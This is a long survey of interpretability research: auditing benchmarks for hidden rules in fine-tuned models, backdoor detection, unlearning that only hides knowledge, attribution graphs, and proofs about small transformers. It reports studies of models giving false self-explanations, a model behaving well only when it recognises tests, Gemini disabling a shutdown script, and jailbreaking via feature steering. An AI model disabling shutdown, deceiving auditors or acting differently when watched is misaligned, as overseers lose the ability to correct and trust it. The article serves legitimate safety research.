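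In part 2 of their study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap looked for planted behaviours by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their test models included some with backdoors, which misbehave only when they see a particular cue, and some that had picked up a trait from training data with no obvious connection to it. Neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours, and comparing weights can point to the neurons responsible. Neurons were also better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison requires a version of the model from before it acquired the behaviour, which doesn't exist for behaviours acquired in its main training.

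### When the model will not explain itself

An auditor with an interpretability tool can usually also question the model. If the auditor could have found the model's rule by questioning alone, finding it is little evidence that the tool helped. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they built a benchmark in which they control what the model reveals.

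The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, based on ten facts about the situation. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the ten facts. For example, a rule might depend on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models also learned to explain each decision truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated facts, and the rest learned only to make the decisions.

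For each model, an agent sees ten decisions and has to predict 90 others. GPT-5.1 works out a rule from the ten cases, and GPT-4.1 applies it. Agents differ only in what else GPT-5.1 receives about the ten cases. One agent gets the model's own explanation. To obtain it, the software starts the model's reply with, for example, "yes, because" and lets the model continue. Other agents get the output of an interpretability tool. Gradients measure how much the balance between "yes" and "no" changes when each fact's representation changes slightly, and relevance patching refines that idea. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

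| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

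When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it for an explanation was the best method. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching helped, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2 points, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

The last row shows, for comparison, a program that uses no language model and no information from inside the network. It tries many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten cases and takes a majority vote. When the explanations were false, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Knowing what form the answer takes helped almost as much as the best tool, but an auditor of a real model would not have that knowledge.

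Relevance patching has a clearer advantage at identifying which facts the rule uses. In the models without explanations, it raised the agents' F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%, while the tree program reached 68.0%. An agent can identify the right facts and still predict badly if it gets a threshold wrong or misses one branch of the tree. Relevance patching also helped more when there were fewer examples. With three decisions instead of ten, it added about 10 points to accuracy in the models with false explanations or none.

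Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here I is the information the tool's output gives about a new decision beyond what the ten cases, the model's explanation and the new case provide. If the tool only repeats the model's explanation, I is 0 and no gain is possible. A gain of 5 points requires I to be at least 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, per decision. Most of the tools did not supply even this small amount in a form the agents could use.

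### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Planting a rule is unnecessary if the question is only how a model reacts to a different prompt, since anyone can change the prompt and look. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this to test explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt in a collection 30 times.
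2. Another model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, has the target answer again and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma made an error in a piece of code that generates random numbers. The agent attributed the error to misleading names for the function's parameters. If this is correct, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

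The result of such an edit is known up to sampling error. If a behaviour occurs in half of 30 responses, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so only large effects are easy to establish. The reason for the effect remains uncertain. The old names may indeed have misled Gemma, or the new ones may simply appear more often beside correct code. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured results as ground truth.

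They then used these results to test three tools that read a model's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder. Each had helped in earlier auditing games. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could call one of the tools up to five times. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The result was the same for two target models and three families of predictor, and did not change after manual and automated attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

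The tools helped in some cases. For the coding error, the natural language autoencoder's output described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. But in other cases the tools' output left out the relevant information or misled the agent, and these failures cancelled out the gains.

The same experiments can also provide training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to predict how edits would change their own answers. Both became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training included no hints. This helps forecast behaviour, but a model can learn to predict its answers without reporting the mechanism behind them.

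### Tools, agents or questions

The tools may lack the relevant information, the agents may fail to use it, or the questions may not require it. *Pando* provides the most direct evidence against some of the tools, because Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' output without an agent. They scored each fact using a tool's output and checked whether facts in the rule scored higher than the others. Gradients and relevance patching did well, with an AUC above 0.79, while sparse-autoencoder features were at chance, about 0.50. The logit lens output mostly reflected which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used that fact in its decision. An agent could not have found the rule from the output of either of these last two tools.

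Using the tools better made little difference in *Pando*. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code spend about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 versions of the agent. On scenarios not used in that search, the best version reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for relevance patching. Even agents that received truthful explanations reached only 81.8%, because ten cases rarely show every branch of a rule, so the gap between 80% and a perfect score does not mean that the agents wasted the tools' output. For those same models, relevance patching achieved about three quarters of the improvement that truthful explanations did.

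*AuditBench* is better evidence that agents can be at fault, since some of its tools were informative by themselves. A tool may produce a page of output in which only one line matters, and an agent may investigate a different one.

The CHIVE results mainly cast doubt on whether the tools suit the questions. Karvonen and colleagues report that the tools' output nearly always included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The agent could usually see both in the transcript anyway. This fits the results of *Pando*, where the methods that helped were those that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact. The CHIVE test would be worth repeating with gradients or activation patching, which give more direct evidence about causes.

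The questions in CHIVE also differ from the ones Anthropic uses the tools to answer. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas an auditor may want to know whether a model knew it was concealing something. More sophisticated behaviour might be represented more clearly in the model, making it easier for a tool to detect. But a claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also point out that most of Anthropic's published case studies lack a comparison with someone who only read the transcript, so readers cannot tell how much the tools added.

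### Judging explanations by practical tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in late 2025, argues for judging interpretability methods by practical tasks. The team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and proposed measuring progress by proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that stands in for a goal researchers cannot yet test, such as detecting a scheming AI.

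Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When the auditors subtracted a vector representing awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They were able to discover that the tests had stopped working without a full account of the network.

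In 2024 the team spent much of their time making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful. They learned more from trying the features on tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few features to hold up better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. A companion post from Google DeepMind concludes that interpretability is good for qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision. It recommends collecting evidence about particular suspicious acts over trying to prove that a model is safe.

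A wrong explanation can still solve a task, and the team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how. Gemini was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This solved the practical problem and fits their explanation. But Gemini would also have complied if it preferred to keep running and acted on that preference only when its instructions left room to. To test which explanation is right, the researchers could give Gemini equally conflicting instructions that have nothing to do with shutdown. If confusion was the cause, Gemini should ignore the second instruction about as often as it disabled the script.

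Test scores can wrongly suggest that a model has forgotten dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget how to carry out cyberattacks. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models' accuracy on 1,987 multiple-choice questions had fallen towards chance, while their general abilities remained. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probability that each model assigned to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable for most of the questions that the original model had got right.

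Measurements of the neurons suggested two explanations. In models trained with the methods that did best on the standard test, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times as active on text about cybersecurity, adding noise that disrupted the answer. With several other methods, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, whereas restoring random neurons had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that those models still contained the knowledge, though Infobae notes that nobody tested whether the models could help with an actual attack.

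Nanda's team anticipated problems like this. They warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only open admissions such as "I should lie now", and they advise researchers to keep asking how a proxy might differ from the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, still says the main risk of the approach is that a proxy task is likely to drift further from its purpose the more people optimise for it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further, arguing that once researchers pursue a metric, it replaces understanding as their goal.

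The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Nanda's team also counts a correct prediction from an explanation as success on a proxy task. But it matters which prediction is tested. Predicting that the models would fail the multiple-choice test was a poor choice, because they would fail it whether they had forgotten the information or were hiding it. It would be much better to predict what happens when someone restores the altered neurons.

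### From planted cases to natural ones

Zhong and colleagues argue that failure on planted cases should worry people more than success should reassure them. Their planted rules were simple, the relevant facts were labelled, and there was only one rule to find. Tools that fail under these conditions seem unlikely to work in a real audit.

This argument holds for difficulty in general but is weaker for particular tools. The sparse autoencoders in *Pando* came from a public collection trained on Gemma before the hidden rules were added. They may have had no feature for what the fine-tuning changed, and might do better on something Gemma had learned in its original training. A planted case can therefore be unfairly hard for a tool as well as unrealistically easy.

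Results from planted behaviours might carry over to natural ones. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a planted behaviour may consist largely of natural parts. But the direct comparisons so far are discouraging. The three tools in CHIVE had all helped in games with fine-tuned models, but they failed to help with behaviour that arose by itself. In the HyVE study, Gemini did well on built circuits and badly on a natural one. Nanda's team hold studies of constructed models to a higher standard because researchers can easily end up studying quirks of the construction. They do, however, praise the auditing game of Marks and colleagues as a test of understanding.

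In auditing games, the auditor also knows that there is something to find. In ordinary use, most suspicions will be false, so an explainer has to be able to report that it found nothing. A game could test this by including models with similar fine-tuning but no hidden aim, and counting how often the auditor claims to find one.

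## Combining findings into a theory of the whole network

An auditor who reports that a model has no hidden aim is making a claim about the whole network. To support that claim, the auditor needs a theory of how the network's components work together. Descriptions of individual components don't provide this, even if every component has a correct one.

A language model might complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A list of its components might include one that fires on Dallas, one that represents Texas and one that makes "Austin" more likely. The list would be the same whether the network works out the state and then recalls its capital, or goes straight from Dallas to Austin and represents Texas for some other purpose. A theory of the whole network has to specify which of these happens.

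A theory also has to include a measure of how much of the computation it covers. If the route through Texas supplies only 30% of the score for "Austin", most of the score comes from elsewhere, and readers should know where the unexplained part enters. Finally, a theory has to predict cases that weren't used to build it. If the network identifies the state before the capital, replacing Texas with California partway through should change the answer to "Sacramento", and the same replacement should have the same effect in a question about Houston.

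To build a theory of the whole network, an AI assistant would have to trace influence between components, group those that work together, name the groups, reconcile conflicting findings, state a mechanism, and derive a new prediction from it. Most published work concerns the first three steps.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025, which are diagrams of how a network gets from one prompt to one output. To draw one, researchers first train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the target's MLPs using a small number of active features. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens. Each arrow has a number showing how much one node directly contributes to another on that prompt.

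The transcoder never imitates the MLPs perfectly, so the graph also has error nodes, which stand for the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's version. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph can't be used to trace what caused it. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has an activation of 10, of which 6 comes from a Texas feature, 3 from a feature for capitals and 1 from an error node. The graph explains 90% of that activation. If every feature receives a tenth of its input from error nodes, three steps back from the output the graph accounts for only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the influence. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did.

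According to Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the graph for even a short prompt can contain thousands of nodes. Researchers remove the least influential ones, look at the passages that activate each remaining feature and the tokens it promotes, and merge features with similar roles into "supernodes" such as "Texas" or "say Austin". They have mostly done this by hand. According to the blog post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an experienced person needs about two hours for a single prompt, and annotating printed activations for the Dallas prompt took several days. Grouping by hand also lets researchers' expectations influence the result, since someone looking for a Texas step can usually find some features to put in it.

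### Grouping and naming by machine

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the whole sequence from tracing to naming. They traced the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of transcoder features, so their graphs have no error nodes. For each neuron they calculated:

attribution = activation × (change in output score per unit of activation)

These graphs leave out neurons whose attribution was below 0.5% of the output score, which is the sum of the scores of the five most likely next tokens. The unexplained part of the graphs therefore lies in those neurons and in the approximations used to calculate attribution.

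Each neuron then received a profile of two lists. One shows how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other shows how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate output. The usual evidence, the text around an activation and the tokens a component directly promotes, misses longer-range effects. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

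Two neurons belong together if both of their lists are similar. The program measures each similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, sets negative values to 0 and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input × output / (input + output)

Two neurons might respond to the same words (a similarity score of 0.9) but push the answer in opposite directions (a score of −0.8). A simple average would give them an overall similarity of 0.05, while the harmonic mean gives 0. With 64 groups, almost no pair of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under standard clustering methods. The groups were still loose, with a silhouette score of 0.19, and a person had to choose the number of groups.

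Language models then wrote two descriptions of each group, one for each list, and scored them by simulation. Arora and colleagues compared the models' descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had already assembled for the Dallas prompt. For inputs, the expert's descriptions scored 0.78 on average and the models' scored 0.77. For outputs, the expert's scored 0.65 and the models' scored 0.81. The comparison favoured the models because it used the best-scoring of 20 attempts for each group. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and simulated from them, so the scores may be higher partly because the wording was its own.

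Switching groups off gives evidence that doesn't depend on a scorer. Normally the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, as expected if the model still represented the state but no longer retrieved its capital. Switching off the group "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, presumably as the start of "Oklahoma City". Both results fit the two-step mechanism that people had found earlier.

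The labels did worse on a problem nobody had solved by hand. Llama sometimes gives dangerous advice to a user who complains of "ridiculous" answers and can't remember which of five pills to take. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups, then switched groups off or doubled their activations and had a model judge 50 replies each time. With all the groups unchanged, 28% of the replies were harmful.

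| Label of the group | Harmful replies, group off | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The top two rows are a real discovery. Thirteen neurons that respond to "pills" hold back the harmful advice, and 23 that respond to "ridiculous" encourage it. But removing the group labelled "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, although the label suggests they would increase. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the harm. Across 150 rewordings of the prompt, a stronger contribution from the "deflection" group was associated with fewer harmful replies, so its label fits the correlation but suggests the opposite of what happened when the group was removed.

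Birardi and Paulo include causal tests in their labelling method. Their program runs a small set of prompts about chosen concepts, groups features by how they respond and labels each group by fixed rules. They then made 45,596 interventions in Gemma-2-2B that swapped one entity for another, and report that the labelled groups steered the model as predicted in all four factual domains they tried. Most labels receive much less causal checking, though the concepts to look for in factual questions are fairly clear beforehand.

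When language models annotate features, the instructions they receive also matter. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives GPT-5 mini five passages for each feature, along with the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. The instructions carefully specify when GPT-5 mini may describe a feature by its output, as in "say Austin", rather than by what activates it.

### Putting questions to a graph

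Once a graph has labels, an agent can use it to answer questions. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents that does this. One such question is whether a prediction depends on spurious features, which happen to occur with the right answer but have nothing to do with it. To find out, an agent can start at the output and follow the strong arrows back from feature to feature until it reaches the input. The agents are ordinary language models without extra training. For each kind of task, they receive written instructions and tools, such as one for steering features.

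The system had three tasks:

- It looked for spurious features in the circuits behind probes.
- It tried to find the secret word in models trained to play Taboo.
- It tried to get a model past its safety training by intervening on features.

On each task, the system did about as well as, or better than, specialised methods that did not use the graph. A general system that can match several specialised ones is useful, especially if it saves hours of expert work. But where the results were about equal, it is unclear how much the graph contributed. The activation-reading tools in the CHIVE study also helped in games with a hidden secret, but then added nothing to what an agent could learn from a transcript.

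An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, so a theory of the network would have to describe what the graphs of many prompts have in common. Arora and colleagues took a step toward this by grouping neurons by their roles across a set of prompts, but each set was about a single topic.

### A theory that people assembled

Human researchers developed the most ambitious recent theory of how a language model is organised. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once without our being aware of them, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues propose that language models have something similar,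 but take no position on whether models have experiences.

They looked for the workspace among representations that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation h in a given layer would affect what the model writes, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in the final residual stream / change in h)

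token scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the network's own matrix for computing token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the same calculation without J. With J included, the result is a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say in some context, though not necessarily this one. Each word corresponds to a direction, and the "J-space" consists of combinations of a few such directions, usually up to 25.

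The theory connects earlier findings that had seemed separate. Other researchers had found the intermediate step of a two-step question in a model's middle layers, and English words in the middle layers of models processing other languages. Both findings would be expected if the middle layers hold a shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then tested the theory, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One set of tests swapped concepts. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps of this kind succeeded 70% of the time. To check that the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept, they split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder:

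| Test | Share of the vector's variance in the J-space | Swaps that worked, J-space part | Swaps that worked, remainder | Remainder, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The theory also implies that many processes can read the same content. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. Most of the failures involved concepts that had barely registered in the lens before the swap.

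Other processes should not need the workspace. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in the passage's language. It still continued writing in Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest J-space directions across many layers reduced performance on two-step reasoning to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification. Anthropic's summary for general readers says that Claude then "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This overstates the result, because the model still solved many maths problems when it could write out its working.

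Most of these tests use the lens both to change the network and to interpret the result. One exception draws on neuroscience, where information enters the workspace abruptly and one reading of an ambiguous input prevails. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to carry content, the activation jumped to that of one country or the other.

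The most original test used a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something when interrupted should also change how it thinks when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues cut off transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, added a question and trained the model to answer by reflecting on its ethical principles. They then tested the model for dishonesty without asking for any reflection, and repeated the test after removing the directions for words such as "honestly" and "truth". Lower scores mean less dishonesty.

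| Test | Before training | Before, words removed | After training | After, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a fabricated software bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Following a hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

A simpler theory, that training on honest text makes a model more honest, would also predict the improvement. Removing the words gives better evidence for the workspace, especially in the first row, where it undid most of the gain and did not affect the untrained model. In the second row, removing the words also made the untrained model worse, so part of the effect there may have little to do with the training.

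Of the things a theory needs to do, this one does well at explaining how components combine and making new predictions. Gurnee and colleagues are open about its coverage. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations, and the theory explains little about how the rest works. Its weakest point is that it can't predict which tasks will need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, but then no experiment could refute the claim that automatic tasks bypass it.

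Outside critics also helped shape the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. An assistant that builds theories would need similar outside criticism, because the people who propose a theory are rarely the best at thinking of tests it might fail.

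### How errors add up

A theory can depend on many descriptions at once, and then a small error rate in each becomes a large one for the whole. Suppose a mechanism relies on 20 descriptions, each 95% likely to be right, and that errors in one are independent of errors in the others. The probability that all 20 are right is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a theory describes 20 components of a network, and each description independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So the theory probably contains a mistake, although every description in it looks reliable. If the components form a chain, the theory also makes 19 claims about how each influences the next. If each of those claims also has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that everything is right falls to 0.95³⁹, or about 14%. For a 95% chance that all 20 descriptions are right, each would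 need to be about 99.7% likely to be right.

If each of 20 descriptions has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is about 36%. If any misunderstanding by the explainer would spoil all 20, that probability is 95%. If the errors never coincide, so that exactly one description is always wrong, it is zero. Descriptions by the same language model probably share some errors, which makes a flawless set more likely than 36%, but also means that a flawed set may contain many mistakes of the same kind.

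Some mistakes matter more than others. If three components each carry the information about Texas, describing one of them wrongly may not change the theory's predictions. But a mistake about the only component that responds to signs that the model is being tested could reverse an audit's conclusion.

### Whether explanations can correct one another

Cammarata, whose audit found one main job for most neuron poles, expects errors to become easier to spot, rather than accumulate, as more of the network is explained. In passages thezvi quotes, he compares interpretability to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which each part you understand limits what the other parts can be, so a wrong explanation should eventually stop fitting its neighbours. He concludes that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, such as deception, because an isolated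 concept has no explained neighbours to check it against. He calls the larger hope, that this might be most of what the field needs, highly speculative.

Suppose that comparing each description with its neighbours exposes 80% of the wrong ones, and that someone then corrects them. The error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the probability that all 20 descriptions are right rises from 36% to about 82% (0.99²⁰).

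Combining descriptions reveals errors only if the descriptions are specific enough to conflict. If a component labelled "Oklahoma" sits between "Dallas" and "say Austin", something is clearly wrong. A component labelled "places" would fit there and in thousands of other positions, so an explainer that writes vague descriptions would produce a map without visible errors.

The descriptions also have to come from separate evidence. If the explainer is given the labels "Dallas" and "say Austin" before it describes the component between them, it will probably write "Texas" whatever the component does. The agreement among the three labels would then not be evidence that they are correct. For the same reason, the connections have to come from measurements on the network, not from a guess about which labels belong together.

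Somebody also has to look for conflicts and act on them. For example, the label "medication safety deflection" remained in the published results even though it conflicted with the effect of switching the group off. A conflict shows only that one of several explanations is wrong, so finding out which one requires a further experiment.

The main weakness of the crossword comparison is that crossword writers make sure there is only one solution, and nobody has done this for neural networks. In very small networks, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations that passed the same tests, so a complete and consistent map could still be wrong. Researchers could measure how well the constraints work by replacing some descriptions in a well-tested map with plausible false ones, then counting how many of the false ones an agent finds when 10%, 50% or 90% of the map is filled in. If Cammarata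 is right, the agent should find a larger share as the map fills in.

Nanda's worry about completeness applies even to a map with no errors. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, the descriptions of the neurons for pointed objects and socks are both correct and don't conflict, so checking neighbours against each other would not reveal a plan that needs both neurons. The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has nearly 460,000 neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs, and a plan might involve many more than two neurons.

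Cammarata's argument is compatible with Nanda's, since the first is about errors in the map and the second is about omissions from it. Tracing real connections, as the attribution methods do, would reduce Nanda's problem, because most pairs of neurons probably never interact in a way that matters. But the traces come only from prompts that somebody ran, so a combination that occurs only in rare circumstances would be missing from them. Auditors most need to know what the model will do in those circumstances.

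### Who has to understand the theory

A correct theory of a large model might be too long for anyone to read. Researchers disagree about how much of the theory a person has to understand, and in what form.

Kim and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which people learn about a model by talking with it. Over many turns, the model estimates what the user knows and adapts its explanations, and the user gradually comes to understand how the model reasons. This could convey concepts that people don't yet have words for. The approach depends on the model's cooperation, and Kim and colleagues accept that it is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because each user's replies change the explanation.

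In an agenda from the University of Oxford, Barez proposes that explanations should come from examining the model's internals and use the language of the user's profession. In one of his examples, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model's suggested diagnosis is a lung infection. The system reports that features for lung infection were highly active and that those for air travel played no part, so the doctor can decide whether the flight matters. Barez has the doctor consider jet lag, but many doctors would think first of a blood clot in the lung, which long flights make more likely. The explanation would still be useful, because it shows the doctor that the flight played no part in the suggested diagnosis.

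He therefore measures success by whether experts catch the model's mistakes, not by whether they find the explanation satisfying. He also argues that a flat list of active concepts is not enough, and plans to use graphs of how concepts combine. The agenda sets out eight research questions and describes a system that does not exist yet. The hardest part may be the translation, which can introduce errors into a correct account, and a doctor cannot check it against the network.

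A third possibility is that nobody needs to understand the theory if a program can check a proof of what follows from it. People would then need to understand only what the proof establishes. That is a much smaller task, but not a trivial one, because someone has to translate "this model will not deceive its users" into a mathematical claim.

These positions suit different purposes. A scientist who wants to learn from a model can tolerate an incomplete explanation, but a doctor needs one that is faithful for the case at hand. An auditor who has to rule something out needs a proof or a theory with known coverage, which a conversation with the model doesn't provide.

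### How far automation has got

There is good evidence that programs can trace influence for a given prompt and group the components involved, although people still choose the prompts, the thresholds and often the number of groups. Programs also name the groups, and on a well-understood circuit their names scored about as well as an expert's. On the less familiar problem with the pills, some of the names were misleading.

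People still do most of the work of reconciling conflicting findings. Agents such as HyVE drop a hypothesis about one component when an experiment refutes it, but nobody appears to have shown that an AI system can work out why two studies give incompatible accounts of the same model and run an experiment to decide between them.

AI systems have stated correct mechanisms for small networks that researchers built for the purpose, and have described most of the components of one ten-component circuit in Llama-3-8B. They have not done this for anything as broad as the workspace theory.

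Programs can derive simple new predictions from their labels, for instance that swapping one entity's features for another's will change the answer accordingly. Birardi and Paulo tested thousands of these. The prediction behind the reflection training instead followed from a claim about the whole model. It concerned a training method that came from the theory, and it could easily have failed. No AI system has yet made a comparable prediction from its own theory of a network and had it confirmed by an experiment.

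## Deriving guarantees and estimates from an explanation

A correct explanation of a network should let us work out how the network behaves without running it on every input. The predictions in the previous section each covered a limited set of prompts. Some researchers set a harder test. They try to derive from an explanation how often the network is right across all inputs of a given kind, using far less computation than running them all. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, while a heuristic argument gives a best estimate that may be wrong and that later arguments can revise.

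### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92% of inputs.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1. If the input is 20, 7, 21, 3, the 21 gets about 77% of the attention and the 20 gets nearly all the rest. If the input is 20, 20, 20, 21, the 21 gets only about 53%, so inputs with several numbers just below the largest are the hardest.

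This explanation suggests that the network will nearly always be right, but doesn't prove it, because it ignores some small contributions from other parts of the network. To get a guarantee, Gross and colleagues first prove that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights gives a number no higher than the network's accuracy. They then run the calculation on each network, and measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations the calculation takes.

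The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every input. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation, but it takes about 140 trillion operations.

A second proof, called cubic, needs to consider only combinations of three numbers. Take the input 10, 30, 50, 20. The proof checks simpler inputs that have the same largest number and the same last number but at most one other value, such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. It keeps the last number because the network makes its prediction at that position. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of 10s and 30s can't push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it must also be right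 on the original one. The proof also avoids checking every order of the numbers by assuming the least favourable one.

The shortest proofs avoid checking even the combinations of three. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so these proofs group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful of them is present.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
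|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

All four guarantees hold for the same networks. The lower figures come from the assumptions the shorter proofs require, not from faults in the networks.

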